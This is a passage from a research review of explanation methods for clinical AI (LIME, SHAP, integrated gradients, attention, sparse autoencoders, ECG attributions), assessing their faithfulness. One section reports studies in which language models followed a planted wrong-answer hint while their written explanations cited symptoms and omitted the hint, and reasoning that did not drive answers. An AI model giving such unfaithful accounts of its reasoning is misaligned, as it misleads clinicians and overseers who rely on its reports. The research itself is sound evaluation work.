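Like LIME, integrated gradients runs the network on cases that could not exist. Its inputs include points between a list of zeros and the numbers that represent a code such as heart failure, and these intermediate points generally don't correspond to any diagnosis.

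### The dispute over attention

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, updates the numbers for each event by mixing in numbers from the other events. Attention weights, which the network calculates and which are positive and add up to 1, set the proportions of the mixture. These weights seem to provide a built-in explanation, in which the events with the largest weights are the reasons for the prediction.

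RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an influential attempt to make attention readable in health records. It works backwards from the latest hospital visit, giving one weight to each visit and further weights to the components of that visit's data. It adds the weighted visits to make a prediction, so an analyst can calculate exactly how much each diagnosis code contributed to the sum. Jin and colleagues list it beside LIME and SHAP as a method that produces good explanations while maintaining performance. However, the weights depend on the codes in the record, so removing one code can change the contributions of the others. A code's contribution to the sum is therefore not the same as the effect of removing it.

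A standard transformer is harder to interpret because, after the first layer, the numbers for each event already contain information from other events. A large weight on Wednesday's potassium could reflect information about Monday's creatinine.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could lead to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each case, which doesn't show that a trained network would arrive at such weights. They also argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what people mean by an explanation. Someone who wants one reasonable account of a prediction, rather than the only correct one, may accept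 attention weights even if other weights would have worked.

Yeo and colleagues found that raw attention can succeed on one measure of faithfulness and fail on another. They tested a transformer trained first to forecast patients' measurements and then to predict death. On MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database, removing the events with the most attention changed the prediction by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.003 for random events, so the network clearly used some of those events. But attention was much worse than chance at selecting a small set of events that would preserve the prediction. Keeping only the top 10% of events by attention changed the prediction by 0.250, while keeping a random 10% changed it by only 0.051.

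Gradient-weighted attention is meant to distinguish attention weights that affect the output from those that don't. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that weight, then combines the products across the network. Suppose potassium has a weight of 0.7 and a gradient of 0, while creatinine has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 1.5. Raw attention ranks potassium first, but gradient weighting ranks creatinine first because its product is 0.3 and potassium's is 0.

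### The MIMIC-IV comparison

Fan and colleagues compared six explanation methods on networks trained with diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. The networks predicted death, length of stay, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each of these three tasks, the researchers trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet that processes events in order, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. This gave nine pairs of network and task.

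Four of the six methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and the version of gradient-weighted attention that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021. The fifth, DeepLIFT, compares the network's internal values with those for a reference case and sends the differences back through the layers in one pass. The sixth, GIM, adjusts gradients to account for how attention can compensate when one of its inputs changes. Fan and colleagues also generated random attributions, which any useful method should beat.

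They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases and compared the methods on the combined score. Gradient-weighted attention has only six results because StageNet has no attention layer of the required kind.

| Method | Beat random | Beat LIME | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
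| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 0 of 9 |

Integrated gradients and gradient-weighted attention were clearly ahead. LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random attributions in three of the nine pairs, and DeepLIFT's three losses all involved networks with attention. Fan and colleagues rank LIME last, but it had the same lead over random attributions as DeepLIFT, which beat it in only five of the nine pairs.

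Six wins out of nine is weak evidence that a method works at all. If the pairs were independent, an uninformative method would beat random attributions at least six times about a quarter of the time, and all nine times only about once in 500. The pairs share tasks and network designs, so these odds are rough, but the difference between LIME and integrated gradients is unlikely to be due to chance.

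### Why LIME may have done so badly

LIME used only 200 artificial records, or samples, to explain each case, while its default for tabular data is 5,000. Random variation in its coefficients would be about five times as large with 200 samples as with 5,000. For a patient record with 400 events, LIME would have to estimate 400 coefficients from 200 samples, too few for ordinary least squares. A penalty on large coefficients makes the calculation possible but also affects which events receive credit. The study is good evidence against using LIME with 200 samples on long records, but it doesn't show how LIME would perform with many more.

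Ketoacidosis cases were also rare. The transformer's accuracy and error figures imply that at most about four in every 1,000 patients had the condition. A random sample of 1,000 would therefore contain only a handful of cases, so the results for this task mostly concern explanations of why patients were not at risk. The transformer also predicted length of stay poorly, choosing the right category for 24% of stays, against 58–59% for the other two networks. A method can faithfully explain a poor network, but the ranking of methods on that network may not apply to a better one. Fan and colleagues suggest that poor training is why gradient-weighted attention did less well there.

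A more basic problem is that the scores depend on removing inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may drop after a deletion simply because the altered case is unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not find a practical test that separated this effect from faults in the network or the attribution method, so they argued from mathematical properties instead.

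Fan and colleagues do not say what replaced a removed input, or which baseline they used for integrated gradients. Both choices could affect the ranking. Yeo and colleagues compared integrated gradients with raw attention under all three kinds of removal. The table shows average comprehensiveness for their basic transformer, across three tasks and two databases.

| Method of removal | Raw attention | Integrated gradients |
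|---|---|---|
| Delete the event | 0.191 | 0.112 |
| Replace with the median | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Replace with the patient's nearest value | 0.053 | 0.060 |

Attention scored far higher than the other methods when the researchers deleted events, but integrated gradients scored highest when they replaced values. Integrated gradients had the highest score of any method on this network when they used the median as the replacement, which was also its baseline. A method may score well partly because it represents a missing result the same way the test does.

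Integrated gradients still did much better than random attributions under all three kinds of removal, which supports part of Fan and colleagues' conclusion. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, scored below integrated gradients in all three, as Kernel SHAP usually did in their study. The evidence for choosing between integrated gradients and attention is weaker, especially since Yeo and colleagues tested attention without gradient weighting.

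### Computing time

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality dataset would take about 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP, and they call both methods computationally infeasible for this kind of work. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests a little over 40 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take around three hours.

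"Infeasible" is too strong for some uses. LIME would take an estimated 1.7 seconds per patient and SHAP 7.8 seconds, and a clinician who opens one record could wait that long. A developer auditing a network once could leave a computer running for 64 hours or divide the patients among several computers. The running time matters more if the developer retrains the network often and needs to explain its predictions for every patient each time.

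LIME's 64 hours, however, covered only 200 artificial records per patient. If the time rises in proportion, the usual 5,000 would take 1,600 hours, or more than two months on the same equipment. More records would probably make LIME's explanations steadier, but they would also make the method much less practical.

Shapley values require especially large amounts of computation for long records. They average over orderings of the inputs, and each ordering requires one call to the network per input, so a record with 500 events needs 500 calls for a single ordering. In the study by Fan and colleagues, integrated gradients used 50 steps regardless of how many events a patient had.

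Gradient-weighted attention needs the least computation, but it only works on networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest adding an attention layer to networks that lack one, and report that this did not harm predictions. Their results support this for death and length of stay, which StageNet and StageAttn predicted about equally well. For ketoacidosis, however, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.17 to 0.06, although another measure of accuracy barely changed. A hospital would need to check the new network's predictions before adopting it to get these explanations.

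### Explanations compared with what happened to patients

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, tested explanations without removing inputs. A monitoring system at an Australian hospital raised a red flag when a patient's vital signs became dangerous, and recorded which sign was responsible. The researchers trained models to predict red flags in the next eight hours. For each correct prediction, they checked whether the explanation's top-ranked input matched the vital sign that later triggered the red flag.

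The researchers tested SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes a network's output back through its layers, but not LIME. SHAP's top input matched the trigger in 48% of cases for a model made of decision trees and 69% for a neural network. Deep Taylor Decomposition's top input matched it in 73% of cases for the neural network. Many mismatches arose because the explanation ranked length of stay first, although it can't trigger a red flag. When the researchers left out patients with an administrative input at the top, the match rose to 75–80% for all three combinations of method and model.

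These figures don't measure faithfulness. If a model relied on length of stay, an explanation that ranked it first would be correct about the model but would count as a failure in the first set of results. An explanation could also match many triggers by naming the same commonly abnormal vital sign for every patient, so the percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the score for that fixed guess.

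The rankings do show that these models relied heavily on indications that clinicians were concerned about a patient. The number of recorded vital signs was among the five most important inputs in all three explanations of the tree model and neural network, and ranked first under Deep Taylor Decomposition. In a second dataset, on children's readmission to hospital, the number of different laboratory tests was among the top three in every explanation. Both counts are plausible predictors, but reducing them would not treat the patient.

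Agreement also fell quickly beyond the first input. For the red-flag models, the explanations agreed on the top input in 84% of cases, the top two in 20%, and the top three in fewer than 3%. The published version of the study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), is subtitled "Untrustworthy but could be useful". Brankovic and colleagues think a fallible explanation may still help a clinician who knows little about a patient, but they would not use one to choose a treatment unless different methods agreed and further checks supported it.

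### Reading features inside the network

Attributions assign credit to individual events, but clinicians often think in patterns, such as failing kidneys or heavy sedation. Two 2026 studies used sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns inside networks trained on hospital records. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then examine which events activate each feature and try to name it.

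Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network called FlatASCEND. The network represents each event with 384 internal numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilt using 16 of its 3,072 features at a time. At the input, almost half of the features responded to only one type of event each. Six layers later, the average feature responded to about 30 types. One feature responded most often to very high troponin, a sign of heart damage, but also to high white blood cell counts and electrolyte treatment. Another responded to three kinds of sedating drugs that patients on ventilators often receive together.

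These features are easy to recognise, but most were not stable. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder from three different random starting points, only 21% of the features from that layer reappeared. The features also left out useful information. On MIMIC-IV, a simple classifier predicting death from the first 48 hours of data scored 0.914 with the network's original internal numbers and 0.836 with the features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier given only counts of each type of event scored 0.864.

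The researchers also tried switching features off. The network had learned that warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, raises a measure of clotting time called INR. If certain features represented a high INR, switching them off should have weakened this link. In four experiments, the effect never fell outside the range produced by switching off random features.

Yeo and colleagues designed their autoencoder specifically for records. Each of its 1,280 features combines a few variables with the periods when the pattern is active. One feature covers rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and a language model labelled it as acute kidney injury with low urine output. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of these labels, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. After retraining, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with about 1%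 for random matches. Sainsbury and colleagues used a stricter requirement, so their 21% isn't directly comparable with this 77%.

There is also better evidence that the network uses these features. When Yeo and colleagues switched off a patient's 26 highest-ranked features, the predicted risk moved by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.10 when they switched off features in random order. Their method had higher comprehensiveness than every competing attribution method on four of five networks when they replaced events with the patient's nearest value, but on only two when they deleted events and one when they used the median.

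Some features remain hard to check against a patient's record. One feature that Yeo and colleagues associated with stable blood pressure also gives weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, but none of the example patients had an NT-proBNP test. They suggest that the network may have inferred something about the marker from other measurements. Without a test result, a clinician can't confirm this.

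## Clinical notes: highlighted words and written reasons

Predictions from clinical notes seem easier to explain than those from laboratory results or diagnosis codes, because the inputs are already words. An explanation can highlight a word such as "intubated" in a note, and a language model can write out reasons for its prediction. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but a clinician still needs to know whether they describe how the network made its prediction.

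### Deleting words from a note

To explain a prediction from a note, LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes a random set of words from each and fits its surrogate as usual. Each word's coefficient sets the strength of its highlight. By default, LIME's software deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so "pain" gets one score even if the note mentions "flank pain" in one line and "no chest pain" in another. Also by default, a copy that has lost half of its distinct words still has half the weight of the intact note in the fit.

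SHAP also deletes words, but it adds them back to an empty note in different orders and averages each word's effect on the prediction. For long notes, the software saves time by adding or removing neighbouring words as a group.

Negation causes trouble for both methods. Suppose a network estimates heart attack risk from the note "no chest pain", with "chest pain" counted as one word.

| Words left in the note | Network's risk |
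|---|---|
| no chest pain | 0.10 |
| chest pain | 0.50 |
| no | 0.10 |
| (empty note) | 0.10 |

This network handles the negation correctly. "Chest pain" adds 0.40 when added to an empty note and nothing when added after "no", so its Shapley value is +0.20, and the value for "no" is −0.20. LIME gives the same two numbers if all four versions of the note have equal weight. The display therefore highlights "chest pain" as a reason for higher risk in a patient without chest pain. A network unaffected by the word "no" would give "chest pain" +0.40 and "no" zero. The score for "no" therefore distinguishes the two networks most clearly, but a reader could easily skip it.

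### LIME on kidney stone notes

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on a network that classified hospital stays as long or short. They used 467 discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones and called a stay long if it exceeded the group's median. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a stay, so the network was not really forecasting. A summary can describe the complications that kept the patient in hospital, so a highlighted word is not necessarily an early warning sign. The paper also discusses SHAP, but its experiments use only LIME.

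To test whether the highlighted words mattered, the researchers deleted LIME's ten top-ranked words one at a time from each of 20 notes. The network's confidence usually fell sharply after one or two deletions, and fell more than when they deleted random words. After three or four, further deletions made little difference. LIME had found words that the network used, but a reader who saw all ten would probably take the lower-ranked ones too seriously. Some of those may have mattered only in combination with words already deleted, just as deleting "no" in the example above has no effect once "chest pain" is gone.

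Many of the top-ranked words also looked useless. The most common across the 20 notes included underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". After the researchers filtered these out, the list contained medical words such as "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an inspection of the bladder with a camera). Words like "and" rank high in this count because they occur in nearly every note. But if the network relied on "Your", perhaps because it appears in the instructions to patients, filtering it out would hide a fault from the developers. Filtering out "no" is riskier still, since it can leave "pain" highlighted without the word that negates it.

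For the last demonstration, Miok and colleagues invented a note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 copies with words missing, and the network gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One copy, which scored 0.778, began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain." LIME fits its surrogate model to the network's scores for copies like this one, much as it relies on impossible patients when it explains a table. The number 86 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the network's score for the intact note. The researchers had trained the network only on patients with kidney stones, so even the intact note was unlike its training data.

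Miok and colleagues warn that LIME's scores for a note will vary between runs, but they did not repeat any explanation to measure this. The concern is reasonable because a long note, like a long hospital record, can require LIME to estimate more scores than it has altered copies to work from. *TT-XAI* (2025) first reduces long notes to keywords to make them more manageable, which would help only if the filter kept negations.

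### Why a highlighted word is weaker than a highlighted lesion

A highlight on "pain" shows that the word affected the score, but the clinician has to guess how the network interpreted it. The highlight has no label that a specialist can check, unlike a patch marked as fluid on a retinal map.

The meaning of a highlighted word often depends on text further away. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a child's record: "Family history includes ADD / ADHD in his brother, father, and sister." If only "ADHD" were highlighted, it would look like the child's own diagnosis. Phrases cause a similar problem because LIME scores "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" separately, although a doctor reads them as one condition.

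A word's meaning also depends on who wrote the note, whereas a lesion on a scan is the same whoever describes it. An intensive care doctor may write "stable" about a patient on a ventilator, and a family doctor may write it about a patient living at home. A survey participant in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) pointed out that notes use both "s/p cardiac arrest" and "s/p PEA arrest" ("s/p" means "after", and PEA is one form of cardiac arrest). A network might score these differently even when they describe the same event. Wording can also reveal who wrote a note. If only the intensive care team uses a certain abbreviation, a network could learn to raise its risk estimate whenever the abbreviation appears, whatever it stands for.

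### Which explanations clinicians preferred

Hou and Wang asked 32 people in the United States to compare four explanations of a network that predicts death in hospital from intensive care admission notes. They recruited through Upwork, a website for freelance work. About 78% of the participants were nurses and only three were doctors, so the results are weak evidence about doctors. The network was weak because its accuracy figures imply that it missed about six in ten deaths.

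Each participant saw one example of each explanation, in random order:

- LIME highlights, with different colours for words that pointed to death and to survival;
- highlights on the 30% of words with the largest attention weights;
- three similar past patients who had the outcome that the network predicted;
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4.

Fifteen participants liked GPT-4's reasons best and 12 chose LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that they had little to do with the outcome. Some of these highlights fell on words such as "of" and "with". Fourteen participants found that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking. GPT-4's reasons increased the confidence of 18 participants, compared with 12 for LIME. The similar-patient explanations were the least popular choice for real clinical work, although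 they built more trust than either kind of highlight.

GPT-4 had the note and the predicted outcome but no access to the network's calculation. It could give good medical reasons why such a patient might die, but if the network had relied on underscores, GPT-4 could not have detected this. The most popular explanation therefore had the weakest connection to the network. Hou and Wang had also checked the examples beforehand for obvious errors and irrelevant content, so participants did not see the methods' worst output. The survey measured which explanations people liked and did not test whether any of them helped people notice a wrong prediction.

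### Asking the model for its own reasons

A language model can avoid this separation by making the prediction and writing the reasons itself. It generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasons can influence the answer only if they come before it. Even then they may have little effect, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself cannot guarantee a faithful explanation.

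Writing reasons first can also make a model's answer worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. When asked to reason step by step before answering, 82 of the models did worse. GPT-4o's average score fell by 3.5 points, or 8%. Numbers and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. The strongest models' scores fell the least, so the drop may be smaller for the models of late 2026.

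*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasons match what drives its answers. The researchers removed one fact at a time from medical exam questions, measured how far the model's answers shifted, and compared this with how often its explanations mentioned the fact. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and insists that she is not underweight. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removing her mental state on arrival shifted the answers most, by 0.32 on the researchers' scale, but none of the explanations mentioned her mental state. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which shifted the answers by 0.10 or less. Over 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often this model mentioned it was only 0.30, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.59.

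*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 exam questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. Redacting the evidence for one step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found a somewhat higher figure with six other models, whose answers changed for 23% of the medical concepts they had cited.

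The models may have used the rest of the evidence despite these low figures, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. Without the silver hair, the other clues could still identify his rare syndrome. Removing one clue at a time therefore underestimates how much the clues matter together.

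A separate experiment by Afolabi and colleagues avoids this problem. They added a hint naming a wrong option to each question, and the models chose that option in 74–85% of cases. The models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint had clearly caused many of the answers. An explanation that cites symptoms when the model followed the hint is unfaithful, even if its medical reasoning is sound. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time.

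Models can also overlook changes in the question. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. The study also tested negations and changes of age or sex. Across 11 mostly small open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of all these edits. The unchanged answer was often acceptable, since two doctors who reviewed 197 edited questions did not agree on any case where the edit clearly changed the correct answer. It is more worrying that the reasoning missed the change, because a clinician reading it would think that the patient had the original condition.

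Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the models' reasoning and found that accuracy barely changed. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer does not depend on it. It may still help a reader, for example by mentioning a test worth repeating, but it doesn't explain the prediction.

### Reasons with quotations that a reader can check

Most of these experiments used short multiple-choice questions, a limitation that *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. When a record is long, a clinician first needs to know whether the cited evidence is in it. "High risk because of worsening kidney function" may sound right but gives nothing specific to look up. A clinician can check a dated quotation from the notes in seconds.

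Passages that a language model quotes as evidence may be missing from the source or have little effect on the model's answer. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked two language models to make predictions about clinical trials from their written protocols and to quote their evidence word for word. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations did not appear in the protocols. One task was to predict whether a trial would finish. When Shen deleted the passages that one model had cited for this prediction, the model returned exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols. On average, deleting cited passages changed the two models' predictions on this task only 1.4 and 1.2 times as much as deleting random ones.

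EviGen, built by Li and colleagues, restricts the language model more. A separate network selects passages from the record and makes the prediction, and integrated gradients scores each passage's contribution. The language model then writes a rationale around exact quotations, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the cited note. In their ADHD example, the predicted risk is 84%. The family history contributes +0.36, and a note describing the boy as an "ex-32 weeker" (born at 32 weeks) contributes +0.28.

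A reader can check the quotation against the note, but the score is an attribution, so it may not be faithful to the network's computation. The medical commentary has the weakest support. The language model adds that very preterm birth raises the risk of ADHD by altering the brain's white matter, but nothing suggests that the prediction network calculated anything about white matter. The quotation is accurate, but calling the birth "very preterm" is questionable because the World Health Organization reserves that term for births before 32 weeks. Li and colleagues call a rationale faithful if the record supports its claims, but such a rationale may not reflect how the network made its prediction.

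The evidence for citations is better in Cedar, a system that predicts outcomes for children with diabetes. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, had a language model cite values from each child's record, mostly structured data with some social information taken from notes. Only 4 of 70,246 cited values failed to match the record. The test allowed an error of 0.5 or 5%, whichever was larger. This is generous for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, because 6.8% and 7.2% would count as a match even though the treatment goal is below 7%. Even so, invented values were clearly rare.

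The values Cedar cited also affected its predictions. Removing the ten most important cited values changed the predicted probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. But removing a single cited value in type 2 diabetes changed the probability by 0.10 or more only about 8% of the time. This supports the view that the low figures from the exam questions partly reflect overlapping clues. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar advantage over random deletion for rationales about medical time series.

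Citations that are accurate and influential can still leave out what a clinician needs. Two specialists judged 63 cases using only Cedar's citations and reasoning. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar got wrong, at least one specialist made the same mistake. Palacios and colleagues found that Cedar mostly assumed a child's condition would stay the same, and that many of its errors were missed changes that had little sign in the record. Checking the cited values would not have exposed those errors.

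Developers can also build the connection between evidence and prediction into the model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* describes rationale extraction, which typically trains two networks together, one to select passages and the other to make the prediction. If the second network receives only those passages, the design resembles the retinal system, whose second network receives only the tissue map. The clinician can then read everything the second network used. But the first network processes the whole note, and its choice of passages can carry information too. For example, it could learn to select the allergy list whenever something elsewhere in the note suggested the patient would die. The second network could then predict death from the presence of the allergy list, and the clinician would see only the allergies, not the real reason for the prediction.

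## Electrocardiograms: a signal that can be marked but not always read

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a list of voltages, like data in a table, but it can also be drawn as a trace, like an image, and software can highlight part of the trace for a clinician to look at. Each heartbeat begins with a small P wave as the heart's upper chambers activate, followed by a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers activate and a broader T wave as they recover. Cardiologists also read the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment, from the end of the QRS complex to the T wave.

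### Masking stretches of a trace

An ECG has far too many voltages for LIME to give each its own coefficient. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel et al., 2021) describes how to apply LIME to stretches of a signal instead. The software cuts the trace into stretches and makes copies in which it replaces a random selection of them with filler values. LIME then works as usual, with one coefficient for each stretch.

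The analyst has to decide where to cut the recording and what to use as filler. The simplest method is to cut at equal intervals. *timeXplain* (2020) lists several fillers, including a flat line at zero, an average of other recordings, random noise, and the corresponding stretch of someone else's recording.

An invented network shows how much these choices can matter. Some heart attacks raise the ST segment, and this network estimates the risk of a heart attack from a recording with ten identical beats, one per second:

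risk = 0.10 + 2 × (average height of the ten ST segments, in millivolts)

One patient's ST segments are all flat and 0.2 millivolts above the baseline, so the risk is 0.50. The table shows LIME's coefficients for this patient, ignoring sampling noise.

| Where LIME cuts the trace | Filler | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Every second, with one whole beat in each stretch | Flat line at zero | 0.04 for every stretch |
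| At the edges of each wave | Flat line at zero | 0.04 for each ST segment, 0 elsewhere |
| At the edges of each wave and halfway through each ST segment | Flat line at zero | 0.02 for each half, 0 elsewhere |
| At the edges of each wave | Other patients' average, 0.05 millivolts in the ST segment | 0.03 for each ST segment, 0 elsewhere |
| At the edges of each wave | The masked stretch's own average | 0 everywhere |

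The first choice highlights the whole trace evenly and the last highlights nothing, although the network is the same throughout.

Masking works especially badly when the abnormality is a missing feature. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating, so the P waves disappear and the heartbeats come at irregular intervals. If a network relies on the absence of P waves, replacing the signal before a QRS complex with a flat line will barely change its score, because there is still no P wave. To reveal this reliance, the replacement signal would have to contain a P wave, for instance from a healthy person's recording.

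The irregular intervals are also hard to highlight, because an interval is a relationship between beats. *Multi-Level Explainable AI for ECG-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection* applied LIME and SHAP to 30-second recordings, and the methods marked hundreds of separate points as important. These points did not show the patterns across several beats that cardiologists look for.

The choice of filler may matter less in practice than the invented example suggests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that filling with zeros and filling with an average usually gave similar results. It also compared eight ways of cutting signals into stretches for SHAP. The number of stretches mattered more than the method of choosing the cuts, and equal lengths did as well as or better than the other methods. But these findings cover many kinds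 of signal, so the filler could still matter a great deal for a particular heart condition.

Displaying an explanation also requires choosing how much of the signal to highlight. *High-gamma and beta bursts in the left supramarginal gyrus* applied LIME to brain recordings and highlighted the 20% of segments with the largest coefficients. This rule always highlights a fifth of the signal, even if the network relied on much less of it or nearly all of it.

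### Do the highlights match what cardiologists mark?

In 2021, researchers at the University of California published a network that detects 38 heart conditions from an ECG, and used LIME to highlight the segments behind each diagnosis. They had collected nearly a million ECGs from 365,000 adults. For 32 of the 38 conditions, the network had at least a 96% chance of scoring an ECG with the condition above one without it. Geoffrey Tison, the senior author, said in *AI Algorithm Matches Cardiologists' Expertise, While Explaining Its Decisions* (Fernandez, 2021) that physicians on the study had reviewed the highlighted segments and found that they "made sense". This is evidence only that the explanations are plausible, and it comes from people involved in the study.

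Many later studies did even less to check their explanations. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations, and only 11% involved clinicians in assessing them. Researchers still use LIME to explain the newest ECG networks, including those in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, made a stricter comparison, using 190 abnormal ECGs on which two cardiologists had marked the abnormal regions. For each network, they calculated the chance that a marked point received a higher score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two methods designed to explain ECG networks scored 0.51 and 0.53, and attention maps from six other networks scored between 0.50 and 0.61. Three of those six diagnosed very well, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 on a similar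 scale, but their attention still matched the markings poorly. The study did not test LIME.

Nguyen and colleagues' own network, IECG, did better because they trained its attention to follow clinical criteria. A program finds the waves in each training ECG, flags measurements outside the normal limits, and keeps those that fit the recorded diagnosis. Training then penalises the network when its attention falls outside the flagged regions. This raised agreement with the cardiologists' markings from 0.61 to 0.76 and left diagnostic accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.89.

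It is less clear that IECG's diagnoses depend on the regions it highlights. When the researchers gave each network only its most highlighted regions, IECG kept more of its accuracy than any other network, as expected if those regions matter. But it also kept the most accuracy when they deleted those regions instead. Other parts of the trace may contain the same evidence, since heartbeats repeat, or the network may rely partly on something it doesn't highlight. IECG also produces only one map for the whole recording, so when a patient has two abnormalities, the map doesn't show which region belongs to which diagnosis.

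### Why tall waves attract the highlights

Some explanation methods favour tall waves whatever the diagnosis. Suppose the network's score rises by 1 for each extra millivolt at the peak of the QRS complex and by 5 for each extra millivolt in the ST segment. If the peak is 1.5 millivolts high and the ST segment 0.1, Gradient × Input assigns 1.5 to the peak and 0.5 to the ST segment, three times as much to the peak even though the network is five times as sensitive to the ST segment. Integrated gradients has the same tendency when its baseline is a flat line at zero, because it also multiplies by the signal's distance from the baseline.

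Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, measured this effect in four networks, each trained to detect one condition. They used clinical guidelines to define the part of the heartbeat that matters for each condition, and cardiologists checked the result. They then added up the attributions over many heartbeats and calculated the percentage that fell inside this region. The table shows four of the 13 methods they tested, along with random attributions. LRP-ε passes the network's output back through its layers, and SIGN is a correction that uses only whether a voltage is positive or negative.

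| Method | Heart block (PR interval) | Poor blood supply (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Plain gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |

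Integrated gradients did very well on the two bundle branch blocks, which change the tall QRS complex, but did worse than random on the two conditions with low-voltage regions. It was one of the two best methods for hospital records in Fan and colleagues' comparison, so a method's success on one kind of data is a poor guide to its performance on another. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random on at least one condition. Testing LRP-ε only on bundle branch blocks would not have revealed its result of 4.6% on the ST segment.

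These percentages measure plausibility, not faithfulness. But each column describes a single network, so the difference between 4.6% and 63.8% must come from the explanation methods. Gumpfer and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, so the results provide no direct evidence about LIME.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, looked at faithfulness and stability instead. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, using one typical beat from each of about 870,000 ECGs. The ten networks for each diagnosis differed only in their random starting weights, but for most of the 12 explanation methods, the average correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.41 to 0.65.

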